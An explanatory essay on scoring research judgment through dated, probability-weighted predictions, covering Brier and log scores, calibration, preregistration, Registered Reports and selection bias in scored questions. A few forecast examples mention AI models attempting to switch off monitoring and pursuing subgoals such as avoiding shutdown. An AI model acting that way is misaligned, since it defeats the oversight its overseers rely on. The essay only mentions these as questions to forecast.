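# Recorded predictions as a test of research judgment

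## What a recorded research prediction is and how it is scored

A recorded research prediction is a dated statement of what researchers will observe and how likely they are to observe it, written before anyone knows the result. Researchers constantly make such judgments without recording them. They decide which idea deserves a month of work, whether a technique that solved one problem will solve the next, or whether a new AI model will behave well once people use it. Colleagues mostly hear these judgments as opinions, as when a reviewer calls a method promising or a supervisor expresses doubts. An opinion like this is a judgment-based assessment, because it rests on the evaluator's view and not on an observed result.

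The prediction "this method will beat the baseline by at least 5 points on this test by the end of June, 70%", where the baseline is the existing method it competes with, can be marked true or false in July. Readers can use the 70% to judge how heavily a miss should count against the forecaster. Someone who wrote only "this method is promising" could defend that claim whatever happened, by saying that the method won on some other test or that it lost but needs more tuning. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, describe the same problem with a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five health outcomes, sees a benefit on one, and decides afterwards that this one was the relevant test. Because of hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once it has happened, researchers may sincerely remember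 making predictions they never made.

### The parts of a record

A usable record has six parts:

- The claim, in ordinary words: what the forecaster believes about the method or the model.
- The registered event, meaning the exact observation that decides whether the prediction came true. Usually it is a named statistic, on a named test, passing a stated value.
- The threshold, which is that value.
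- The probability that the event will occur.
- Two dates: the day of the forecast, and the day by which the event must have happened.
- The resolver, a person or procedure that later decides, under rules fixed in advance, whether the event occurred. That decision is the resolution.

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, used records much like this to study AI research agents. Six models read recent papers on language processing and proposed small follow-up experiments. Before any experiment ran, the model proposing it wrote a hypothesis, the closest earlier work and a single registered event with its threshold, and then gave a probability. A separate AI agent, which saw neither the forecast nor the name of the proposing model, carried out the experiment. Kanke then deleted the results that this agent had submitted and reran its evaluation on a fresh machine to determine whether the event had occurred.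 The agent that made the forecast took no part in the resolution, although for 58 of the 412 completed experiments the agent that wrote the code was a separate instance of the same model. Keeping forecasters out of the resolution is a sensible precaution with people too, because they have an incentive to interpret borderline results in their own favor.

A prediction's threshold and probability have to be read together. Four sets of proposals in Kanke's study tested the same idea, that a language model's own prediction errors damage its output more than random errors of the same size. Three AI reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three of the proposals required a gap of 5 percentage points, and their results cleared it. The fourth required 8 points, and its result fell short. The fourth proposer may have understood the matter just as well as the others, because giving an 8-point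 threshold a 30% probability may express exactly the same beliefs as giving a 5-point threshold 60%. The resolution settles whether the predicted event happened, but whether the claim is true remains open to argument.

Forecasts about research can concern an experiment's result, the transfer of a method or the future behaviour of a model. Some invented examples:

- An experiment's result: "Removing duplicate documents from the training data will cut the model's error rate on the held-out test by at least 2 percentage points when the run ends on 14 March; 65%."
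- Method transfer, or whether a technique that works in one setting works in another: "The lie detector we trained on model A will label at least 80% of statements correctly on model B, without retraining, by 30 September; 35%."
- Future model behaviour: "The developer's published safety tests for its next flagship model, if it appears before 2028, will report attempts to switch off monitoring in more than 1% of runs; 20%."

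The forecaster has less control over the conditions with each item down the list. An experimenter runs the training job herself. Transfer depends on differences between two settings that nobody has fully listed, and the record from social policy is discouraging. In *Forecasting Research Results*, a talk on predicting social-science experiments, the economist Eva Vivalt reported that anyone who uses a database of past programme evaluations to predict the effect in a new study should expect an error larger than the effect itself. The forecast about the flagship model depends on a product that does not exist yet and on its developer publishing the number.

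### Forecasts and analysis plans

Preregistration, a well-known way for scientists to commit in advance, differs from forecasting. Researchers who preregister a study post their design and analysis plan to an independent registry before they see the outcomes. Nosek and colleagues explain that this separates tests chosen beforehand from explanations found in the data. The plan specifies how the researchers will analyze the data, but it doesn't have to include a prediction of the results, let alone a probability. A researcher with no idea how the study will come out can therefore write a flawless plan. A plan also binds only the team that runs the study, whereas anybody can forecast the result.

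A registered event needs to be as precise as a good plan, and in one respect more precise. Nosek and colleagues imagine a researcher who plans to observe 100 infants but recruits only 60, and some of them fall asleep during the procedure, a possibility her plan doesn't mention. She can report what she changed and why, and her preregistration keeps most of its value. But the resolver of a forecast on the same study has to answer yes or no, or void the question, and the answer could depend on whether the sleeping infants are counted.

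A study can have both an analysis plan and recorded predictions. In a pilot, *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) collected 772 predictions from 106 people about three large field experiments. The *Journal of Development Economics* had already accepted the plans for these experiments, and nobody yet knew the results. For a programme of home visits in Mozambique, 73 respondents predicted on average that the visits would raise HIV testing by 0.23 standard deviations. The plan sets out how the team will estimate that effect, and the forecasts let readers judge how surprising the eventual estimate is. The pilot also showed that a recorded prediction partly reflects the form used to collect it. Respondents who answered on a slider running to one standard deviation in each direction gave an average forecast of 0.21, while those whose slider stopped at half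 a standard deviation gave 0.12, although almost none of them chose a value at the end of the scale.

Registration began in medicine. According to *Preregistration of animal research protocols*, the first clinical-trial registries date from the 1980s, mostly in HIV research; a 1997 US requirement led to the launch of ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000; and in 2005 the leading medical editors made registration a condition of publication. Registered Reports go further, because the journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever it finds. Null results appear more often in this format. The neuropsychology journal *Cortex* launched it in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. However, *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) traced a prototype to a parapsychology journal of the mid-1970s. Researchers began collecting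 forecasts systematically more recently. Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt called for this in *Predict science to improve science* (2019), arguing that transparency efforts had neglected it. The website that followed, the Social Science Prediction Platform, posted 100 projects between 2020 and 2024 and received 53,298 forecasts on them, according to *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025).

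### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The arithmetic of scoring comes from weather forecasting. Write *p* for the probability that the forecaster stated and *y* for the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all the questions, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The logarithmic score charges −ln *p* when the event occurs and −ln(1 − *p*) when it does not, again averaged, and again lower is better. Here is a forecaster with three resolved questions:

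| Forecast | Outcome | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 0.6 | no | 0.36 | 0.916 |
| 0.2 | no | 0.04 | 0.223 |
| Average | | 0.137 | 0.415 |
| Always saying 0.5 | | 0.25 | 0.693 |

The average Brier score is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04)/3 = 0.137, which is better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 0.5 to every question. The failed prediction, which was given a probability of 0.6, contributes 0.36 of the 0.41 total. Three questions are far too few to show anything about a forecaster.

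The two scores treat confident mistakes differently. If an event fails to occur after a forecast of 0.9, the Brier penalty is 0.81 and the logarithmic penalty is 2.3. After a forecast of 0.99, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.98, while the logarithmic penalty doubles to 4.6. After a forecast of 1, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, and the forecaster's average stays infinite however good later forecasts are. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

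Brier scores from different papers can be compared directly only if they use the same convention. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his score runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern one. Some statisticians flip the sign so that higher is better.

Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and he wanted a rule that forecasters could not play. Under many schemes of the time a forecaster did better by studying the scoring system than by studying the sky, and ended up forecasting something other than what he expected. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability *q* and reports *p*. The expected Brier penalty is

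$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q$$

$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster cannot change *q*(1 − *q*). The other term is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so only reporting the probability they actually believe minimizes the expected penalty. Someone who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give absolute error, the distance between *p* and *y*, as an example. Under that rule, the same forecaster expects an error of 0.42 for honestly reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

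Forecasters can also avoid choosing a single threshold by stating a probability distribution over the size of an effect. The continuous ranked probability score, described in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), then adds up the Brier penalties at every possible threshold. In a case like Kanke's, the proposer would not have to choose between 5 points and 8. However, the forecaster has more to state, and most people find a yes-or-no question easier to answer.

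### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

A single average score does not distinguish between two separate abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so about 80% of the events to which a forecaster gives a probability of about 0.80 should occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that occur than to those that do not. Brier printed a series of 85 rain forecasts that showed considerable discrimination but little calibration, because the probabilities were far too high. When the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time; when he put it below 20%, it rained 7% of the time.

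Miscalibration of that kind is comparatively easy to repair, since a reader who knows the history can take "80% or more" to mean "about half". No relabelling helps a forecaster who cannot tell the days apart. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, turn this into a measurement. They recalibrate the forecasts as well as the data allow, see how much the score improves, and split the original score into three parts:

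$$\text{score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Uncertainty here is the inherent difficulty of the questions, which they measure by the score of a constant forecast.

The usual minimum to beat is a base-rate forecast, which gives every question the average frequency of similar events and takes no insight into any particular case. If the frequency is right, this forecast is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. In the three-question example, one event in three occurred, so a constant forecast of 1/3 would have scored 0.222, which is harder to beat than the 0.25 from forecasting 0.5 every time. Many forecasts do worse than the base rate. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* reports four methods for predicting which of 73 psychology findings would hold up when other teams repeated the experiments. All four did worse than the base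 rate, and the best scored 0.289, which is also worse than forecasting 0.5 every time.

That comparison was a little harsh on the methods, because its base rate came from the outcomes they were trying to predict, which no forecaster has in advance. Kanke used a fairer reference forecast for experiments based on each paper, the rate at which events had occurred for the other six papers in the study. This forecast scored 0.240, and the AI agents scored 0.192, a fifth lower. Meteorologists call that proportional improvement a skill score.

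Scores need a reference of this kind because, as Gneiting and Raftery warn, raw scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same questions. In Kanke's results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.120 on forecasts of its own experiments and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.222 on forecasts of its own, but most of the gap comes from their choice of questions. Astra had set strict tests, and its events occurred only 20% of the time, against 55% for Fable. Constant forecasts at those two rates would have scored 0.16 and about 0.25.

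## The case for scoring research judgment against recorded predictions

Keeping a scored record takes effort, and the people who think it worthwhile usually begin with hindsight.

In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed *The American Soldier*, a huge study of US troops in the Second World War. *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, an article in the magazine Behavioral Scientist, describes how he first gave readers false versions of some of the findings, each with a ready explanation. He wrote that soldiers from the countryside had kept up their spirits better than men from the cities because they were used to hardship, and that southerners had stood the heat of the South Sea islands better than northerners because they were used to heat. He then revealed that the city men had been in better spirits and that the southerners had coped no better with the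 climate. He argued that readers would have found the real findings just as obvious.

When a colleague says that everybody expected a result, that is weak evidence of what anybody expected. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt start from this problem in *Predict science to improve science*. Scientists value a new result partly for how far it departs from what their field believed, but they usually judge that after reading the result, and no field keeps a systematic record of its earlier beliefs. Researchers who collect forecasts before the data arrive can measure how surprising the result is. A group of alignment researchers similarly asked for predictions about a maze-solving network before publishing what they had found inside it.

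Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, give an example in which forecasts change how a result looks. Researchers in many countries handed "lost" wallets to strangers and counted how many were returned. People returned 39% of the wallets without money, 57% of those holding $13 and 66% of those holding $94. This is easy to explain afterwards, since keeping a lot of money feels more like theft. But economists had predicted 69%, 69% and 66%. They expected the money to make almost no difference, and their forecast was right for the $94 wallets but much too high for the wallets without money.

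Vivalt points out in The Conversation's *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice* that a result that experts didn't predict can have two explanations. Something may have gone wrong in the study, or, if the design was good and other teams get the same result, the experts may have misunderstood how the world works. Comparing the result with the forecast shows readers that there is something to explain, but not which explanation is right.

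### Null results and the choice of experiments

Journals are reluctant to publish null results, meaning estimates that the data cannot distinguish from zero. Vivalt argues that a null result becomes interesting if experts had predicted an effect, so researchers should compare their estimate with the average forecast as well as with zero. In an imaginary study, an $8,000 scholarship for low-income students raised the share who completed a degree by an estimated 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9. The estimate is 0.4 standard errors from zero, so the result is null. If experts had forecast a rise of 5.7 points, the estimate would be 1.6 standard errors below their forecast, which suggests that they were wrong but does not establish it. With a standard error under about 2.3, the same estimate would have been enough to reject their forecast at the usual 5% level.

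The scholarship study comes from an experiment that tested whether forecasts make null results easier to publish. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) showed 480 economists descriptions of four studies each. They randomly varied whether the main estimate was large or close to zero, and kept the sample size and standard error the same. The economists rated the null versions 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published. Adding an expert forecast of a large effect increased this penalty by another 6.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 11.4), although it should have reduced the penalty if Vivalt's argument were right about journals. A forecast of no effect made no detectable difference.

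This counts against the proposal, but not decisively. The economists were guessing what journals would do, and only 3.4% of the researchers whom Chopra and colleagues invited took part. In the scholarship example, at least, the null result was also too imprecise to overturn the forecast, so a reader could reasonably have given it little weight. A forecast can still help a careful reader see why a null result matters, but it probably won't change what journals publish.

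The last part of the proposal is to use forecasts to choose which experiments to run. *Predict science to improve science* imagines a research team that advises a city on recruiting a more diverse police force. The team has a dozen ideas but only enough potential applicants to test three. Its members have recorded forecasts for years, so the team knows whose forecasts have been accurate and can give those people more weight. It can then drop the ideas that will probably fail, or pick the ones it would learn most from.

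Those two rules can recommend different experiments. An idea with a 95% chance of success easily passes the first rule, but testing it would teach the team little. Uncertainty alone is not enough either, because an intervention may be hard to predict and still be unlikely to turn out the best, as Vivalt notes in The Conversation. Researchers often use "research taste" to mean choosing well among such options before seeing any results, and a scored record gives a team some evidence about who has it. It is less clear whether teams that keep records go on to choose better experiments. Evans and colleagues, who collected 104 papers containing forecasts of research results, list the "limited evidence on causal effects of collecting forecasts" among their caveats.

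### Predicting a fact and fitting it

Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* sets out a more general argument from philosophers for writing predictions down. Predictivism is the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it. The philosopher Patrick Maher illustrated this in 1988 with an example in which someone tosses a coin 99 times and gets a jumble of heads and tails. Adel watches and writes down the sequence. Peter sees none of the tosses but had predicted every one correctly. Both now say that the hundredth toss will be heads. Most people would trust Peter's list of 100 tosses far more than Adel's, even though the two are identical and would deserve equal belief if only the match between theory and data counted.

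They trust Peter's forecast because his record is strong evidence that he has a reliable method. The chance of guessing 99 fair tosses correctly by luck is 1 in 2⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Even an observer who had given Peter a one-in-a-billion chance of having a reliable method should now favor that explanation over luck by more than 10²⁰ to 1. Adel's list would have matched the tosses whatever his abilities, so his forecast of the next toss is still worth no more than a guess.

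Maher defined the reliability of a method as the probability that a theory is true, given that the method produced it. Choi explains that a method can be any way of arriving at theories, from reading the literature to having dreams, and can belong to a person, a laboratory or a whole discipline. A scored record is an attempt to estimate this reliability for a researcher. The record has to include failures, because anyone who sees only a method's successes will overrate the method.

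Another philosopher, Marc Lange, replied that foresight matters less when the pattern is obvious. If the coin had alternated between heads and tails for all 99 tosses, Adel's forecast would deserve about as much trust as Peter's. This seems right, and it suggests that a record is most useful for judging people whose reasons others cannot easily inspect, as is the case with much expert intuition.

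The usual explanation of why fitting is the weaker test is overfitting, which the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober put at the center of the debate in 2004. A theory with enough adjustable parts will match the accidents in the data that its author used, and those accidents won't recur. Statisticians can say exactly how large the problem is in simple cases. Suppose a researcher fits a linear model with *k* adjustable coefficients to *n* measurements, that the model has the right form, and that the random noise in the measurements has variance σ². The average squared errors are then

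$$\text{on the fitted data: } \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right), \qquad \text{on new data from the same settings: } \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{k}{n}\right).$$

With 20 measurements and 10 coefficients, the error is 0.5σ² on the old data and 1.5σ² on the new, three times as large. A reader who knows *k* can correct for this. In most research nobody knows *k*, because it in effect includes every analysis the researcher tried, or would have tried had the data looked different. Choi borrows an example from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, in which a social scientist studies whether Democrats and Republicans do better on maths problems about health care or about the military. The scientist could analyze only the men, on the theory that men are more ideological, or only the women, on the theory that women respond more to context. Either choice sounds principled after the fact. A forecast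 made before the data exist avoids this problem, however many adjustments the forecaster made beforehand.

Data can strongly support a theory even if they were known before it. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, but physicists still counted it as strong evidence for general relativity because he had not used it to construct the theory. Most philosophers in this debate therefore ask whether the theorist used the data, regardless of when the data came in. Outsiders can rarely check that, however, and a dated forecast is the simplest proof that the theorist did not use the data.

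Some predictivists went further and held that a theory gets no support at all from a fact it was built to fit. Choi reports that philosophers of science have largely rejected this strong version. On the weaker versions, a successful prediction is a sign of something else valuable, such as a reliable method. For Deborah Mayo, it is a sign of a severe test, one that would probably have exposed any flaws in the theory.

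On the other side, Finnur Dellsén has pointed out that people who have made a prediction have a motive to massage the data to fit it, whereas people still looking for a theory can accept whatever data they get. Choi answers that preregistration limits this. For forecasts, a separate experimenter and resolver, as in Kanke's study, offer better protection.

### What preregistration and Registered Reports changed

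If predictivists are right, science needs trustworthy records of what researchers planned and expected. Ordinary preregistration has been a disappointing way to get them. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, meaning results that support the hypothesis, but did not find this. Choi reviews other work showing that researchers often depart from their plans. By one estimate, close to half of the registrations on a major repository never lead to a publication, and about a quarter remain unpublished because the researchers found no clear positive result. A prominent 2023 paper credited preregistration and similar practices with producing highly replicable findings. It was retracted after critics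 noticed that it had no control condition and that its authors had not preregistered their main causal claim.

There is better evidence for Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

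A little algebra shows how odd the 96% is. Let π be the share of tested hypotheses that are true and *w* the power of the studies, which is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. If false hypotheses pass 5% of the time, then

$$\text{share of positive results} = \pi w + 0.05(1-\pi).$$

For 96% of results to be positive without selective reporting, both π and *w* would have to exceed 95%. Scheel and colleagues made a similar argument with a threshold of 90%, and Choi notes that earlier research contradicts both assumptions. If half of the hypotheses were true and the studies had 80% power, 42.5% of the results would be positive. Almost everyone in the published record of ordinary psychology papers appears to have been right, so the record is nearly useless for telling good judges of hypotheses from bad ones.

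It is harder to say how much of the 52-point difference comes from the format, because Registered Reports attract different researchers and different kinds of studies. The psychologist Stuart Ritchie, in *Doing science backwards*, suspects that more careful scientists choose the format and that researchers often use it to repeat experiments whose results looked dubious. Both habits would lower the share of positive results even if advance acceptance had no effect. The algebra still shows that something is wrong with the 96%, but it doesn't show that ordinary papers would have 44% positive results if researchers reported everything.

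Matching Registered Reports more closely with ordinary papers helps somewhat. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, paired each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary papers and again found fewer supported hypotheses in the Registered Reports, but warned that the cause remains open. Another team asked 353 researchers to review 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, half of the pairs shared a lead author or a journal. The reviewers rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigor and saw no difference in novelty. In the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor*, Courtney Soderberg, who co-led the study, called the matching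 the strongest strategy available short of a randomized trial.

A randomized trial would settle the matter, and Nosek proposed one in *Randomized Trial of Registered Reports* (2022). In June 2026, *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* still described the evidence in psychology as limited.

### Ideas judged before and after execution

Preregistration and Registered Reports deal with what happens to results. Much of research judgment comes earlier, when reviewers, funders and supervisors decide whether an idea deserves any work. There is unusually direct evidence that opinion can mislead at this stage. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out research ideas that experts had already rated on paper.

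The ideas came from an earlier study by the same group, in which expert reviewers had rated proposals written by human researchers and by an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. All of them concerned language models, on topics such as bias, coding and factual accuracy. For the new study the team recruited 43 researchers and gave each one a single idea, chosen at random within the topics that the researcher preferred. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea, without being told which. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and handed in their code and a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas had come from either, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The average scores, out of 10, were as follows:

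| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, and all the differences were statistically significant. After execution, the AI ideas scored lower on every measure. Their overall score fell by 1.98 points and that of the human ideas by 0.63, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.004). It is much less certain that the human ideas were better after execution. If each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, the human ideas are significantly ahead on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, and when the scores are averaged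 for each idea, none of the differences is significant.

Si and colleagues checked for more mundane explanations. Poor execution is unlikely to be one, since reviewers rated the two groups almost equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. The people working on AI ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours against 113, but knew their topics slightly better. Six of the AI proposals included evaluation by human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, which the executors replaced with cheaper automatic scoring. This removed something the first reviewers had liked, but excluding those six projects did not change the conclusions.

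The reviewers' comments offer a better explanation. When they had only a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work and rated how exciting that would be. One admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". When reviewers could see the experiments, they looked at whether the method had beaten simple alternatives, and noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that almost nobody had raised before.

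On most measures, an idea's scores before execution correlated only weakly with its scores afterward. The first reviewers' average rating for the human ideas' expected effectiveness, 4.83, was close to the later average of 4.78, but averages can match even when the individual judgments are wrong. For the AI ideas, excitement scores before and after execution were negatively correlated, so the proposals that had excited reviewers more tended to be rated less exciting once the work was done.

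The later scores are better informed but still opinions, so the study compares two sets of judgments rather than a forecast with an observed event. A 6 for expected effectiveness is also not a probability. If each of the first reviewers had recorded a probability that the method would beat a named baseline, we could now calculate a Brier score for each reviewer and find out whether some saw what most missed.

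Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also several generations old, so the result is poor evidence about the ideas current AI systems produce. The finding about reviewers depends less on the model but still depends on the kind of idea. Si and colleagues used only proposals for new prompting techniques, because people could test those within three months on a small budget. They caution that the findings may not extend to research that requires complex modeling or large-scale training.

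## The case that checkable questions are an easy sample

Si and colleagues studied prompting methods because people could test them within three months. Every scored record is similarly restricted to judgments that some outcome has settled. People who consult a record usually want help with other judgments, such as whether a line of work will still matter in ten years, or whether a safety method will work in a system that nobody has built yet. Question selection bias is the distortion that arises when the scored questions differ from the judgments one wants to assess. The worry is that the scored questions tend to be easier, so a record shows how well someone handles easy cases.

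### How judgments drop out of the record

The most obvious restriction is to short horizons, since a record helps only if outcomes arrive while somebody still needs it. The forecasting tournaments that identified "superforecasters", the people with the best results over many questions, asked about events a few weeks to several months away, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that most evidence on human forecasting concerns geopolitical events within two years. They also cite work in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead still beat simple extrapolation from base rates on some types of question, but were much less accurate than over two years. Some skill therefore persists at long horizons, but a good score on next quarter's questions probably overstates how much.

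Question writers also need something they can measure cleanly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people wanted to know how many would catch the virus, but it was far easier to count confirmed cases, which also depended on how many people got tested. Research has many substitutes like this. A researcher may believe that a model reasons better than its predecessor, but the question that can be checked is whether it scores 5 points higher on a particular test.

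Sometimes people can't agree on what would count as the predicted event. Rosenberg and colleagues asked forecasters whether, by 2030, at least four peer-reviewed examples would show AI models independently pursuing "convergent instrumental subgoals", meaning aims such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown that would serve almost any final goal. Many of the forecasters thought the underlying idea was very important. But one complained that the probabilities depended so heavily on who judged the examples that the forecast was "essentially meaningless". Another expected such demonstrations to be easy to produce and so would learn little from them. A question writer can tighten the wording until people agree on what counts, but the resulting question may no longer be about something important.

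Forecasters who choose their own questions (or, like some AI agents, their own thresholds) influence how hard their predictions are. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who answers only when she is 95% sure expects a Brier score of about 0.05, while an equally calibrated one who answers when he is 60% sure expects 0.24. Somewhat reassuringly, *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) reports that good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones, so at least in that data, people did not generally get good records by answering very few questions.

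Statisticians can correct for some of this. *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, by Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, develops methods for evaluating forecasters that account for the difficulty of each question. These methods need forecasts and an outcome to estimate a question's difficulty, so they can't help with judgments that nobody turned into questions.

### Why finished papers look predictable

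Publication also removes judgments, though less visibly. Rohin Shah, who has worked as a research scientist at DeepMind and edited the *Alignment Newsletter*, explained on the forum LessWrong why forecasting the results of published machine-learning papers is much easier than forecasting a project that has just begun. A reader of a finished paper knows that the method probably worked, because otherwise the researchers wouldn't have published it. The introduction also reveals the result. If researchers hoped that an algorithm would score higher in Atari games but found that it only learned faster, they would write an introduction about how quickly humans learn.

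Shah reviewed his own papers and found only two in which he could have predicted how the first algorithm he tried would perform. Neither was typical, since he wrote one to communicate an idea rather than to discover anything, and the other reported what he had planned as baselines for later, less predictable work. He wasn't sure he could have predicted even the second result, because he could think of other projects with an equally convincing story where the first attempt had failed.

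In a more typical project, on inferring people's preferences from the state of the world around them, the central idea never changed, but the first algorithm failed in some cases. Shah later presented experiments with a better algorithm and said that some of the results confused him. Several people in the audience thought for a while and explained why he should have expected exactly those results. He was not convinced, and eventually found that a mathematical result his team had borrowed was extremely noisy in their setting. When they derived a better version, the experiments came out as he had originally expected, which showed that the audience had found a good explanation for results caused by a flaw in the method.

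Some people in the discussion thought that researchers could predict the results of most machine-learning experiments, and that an unfinished project at the alignment group Redwood Research was a rare exception. Shah suggested, without vouching for it, that these people had mostly practiced predicting on finished papers. On this explanation, they had to make predictions about Redwood's project before knowing whether it would lead to a paper, so they noticed that its outcome was uncertain.

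The psychology papers that Scheel and colleagues compared show how much the choice of papers can change a forecaster's score. A forecaster who knows nothing about psychology and gives every hypothesis a 96% chance, the success rate in the ordinary papers, would get an excellent Brier score of 0.04 on those papers. On the Registered Reports, where 44% of hypotheses succeeded, the same forecast would score 0.52, about twice as bad as answering 0.5 every time. A test built from ordinary papers would reward this forecaster for knowing that journals mostly print successful results.

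### How a record can rank the wrong researcher first

Selection does the most damage when it affects two people differently. Suppose that an outcome eventually settles 60% of each researcher's judgments and never settles the other 40%. Researcher A is right on 85% of the first group and 55% of the second. Researcher B is right on 78% and 75%. For every 1,000 judgments that each of them makes, the numbers are:

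| | Judgments | A is right on | B is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome settles them | 600 | 510 (85%) | 468 (78%) |
| No outcome settles them | 400 | 220 (55%) | 300 (75%) |
| All | 1,000 | 730 (73%) | 768 (76.8%) |

Anyone who goes by the record will prefer A, although B has the better judgment overall. Collecting more data of the same kind makes this worse, because it only increases everyone's confidence that A is ahead by 7 points. Write *r* for the share of judgments that an outcome settles. B is better overall whenever

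$$(1-r)\times(\text{B's lead on the rest}) > r\times(\text{A's lead on the record}).$$

Here the left side is 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 and the right side is 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.042. With the same accuracy rates, A would deserve first place only if outcomes settled more than 74% of the judgments.

The example is invented, and nobody can observe the second row of the table in real life, so the example doesn't show that such reversals are common. But the case is plausible, since A could be an engineer who is excellent at predicting the results of next month's experiments, and B someone who thinks more carefully about what the experiments are for.

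Selection can also leave a record with nothing to say about a dispute, even if every question in it is fair. When an observer is deciding between two views, a result changes the odds by a simple rule:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{view 1})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{view 2})}.$$

If both views gave the event a 90% chance, the outcome doesn't change the odds between them, because the likelihood ratio is 90/90 if the event happens and 10/10 if it doesn't. A thousand such questions could show that people on both sides are well calibrated without helping anyone choose between the views. Near-term questions are often like this, because both views have to fit the same past and the next few months usually resemble the last few.

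### The search for a bet on AI progress

The alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano ran into this problem in 2021. Christiano expected AI progress to be steadier than Yudkowsky did. They debated at length in writing and tried to find something to bet on.

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it surprisingly hard to agree on a bet. Yudkowsky listed outcomes he thought more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended, and a developer spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano replied that he didn't expect many such programmers either, or training on that scale before humanity had already faced the danger from AI. He was willing to bet on rapid growth but found the terms unsatisfying, because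 Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end. The two also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely. Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that they found no clean disagreements "that would resolve before the end of days".

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school students attempt six problems. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold in it. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard, and Christiano confirmed that the question had resolved as "yes".

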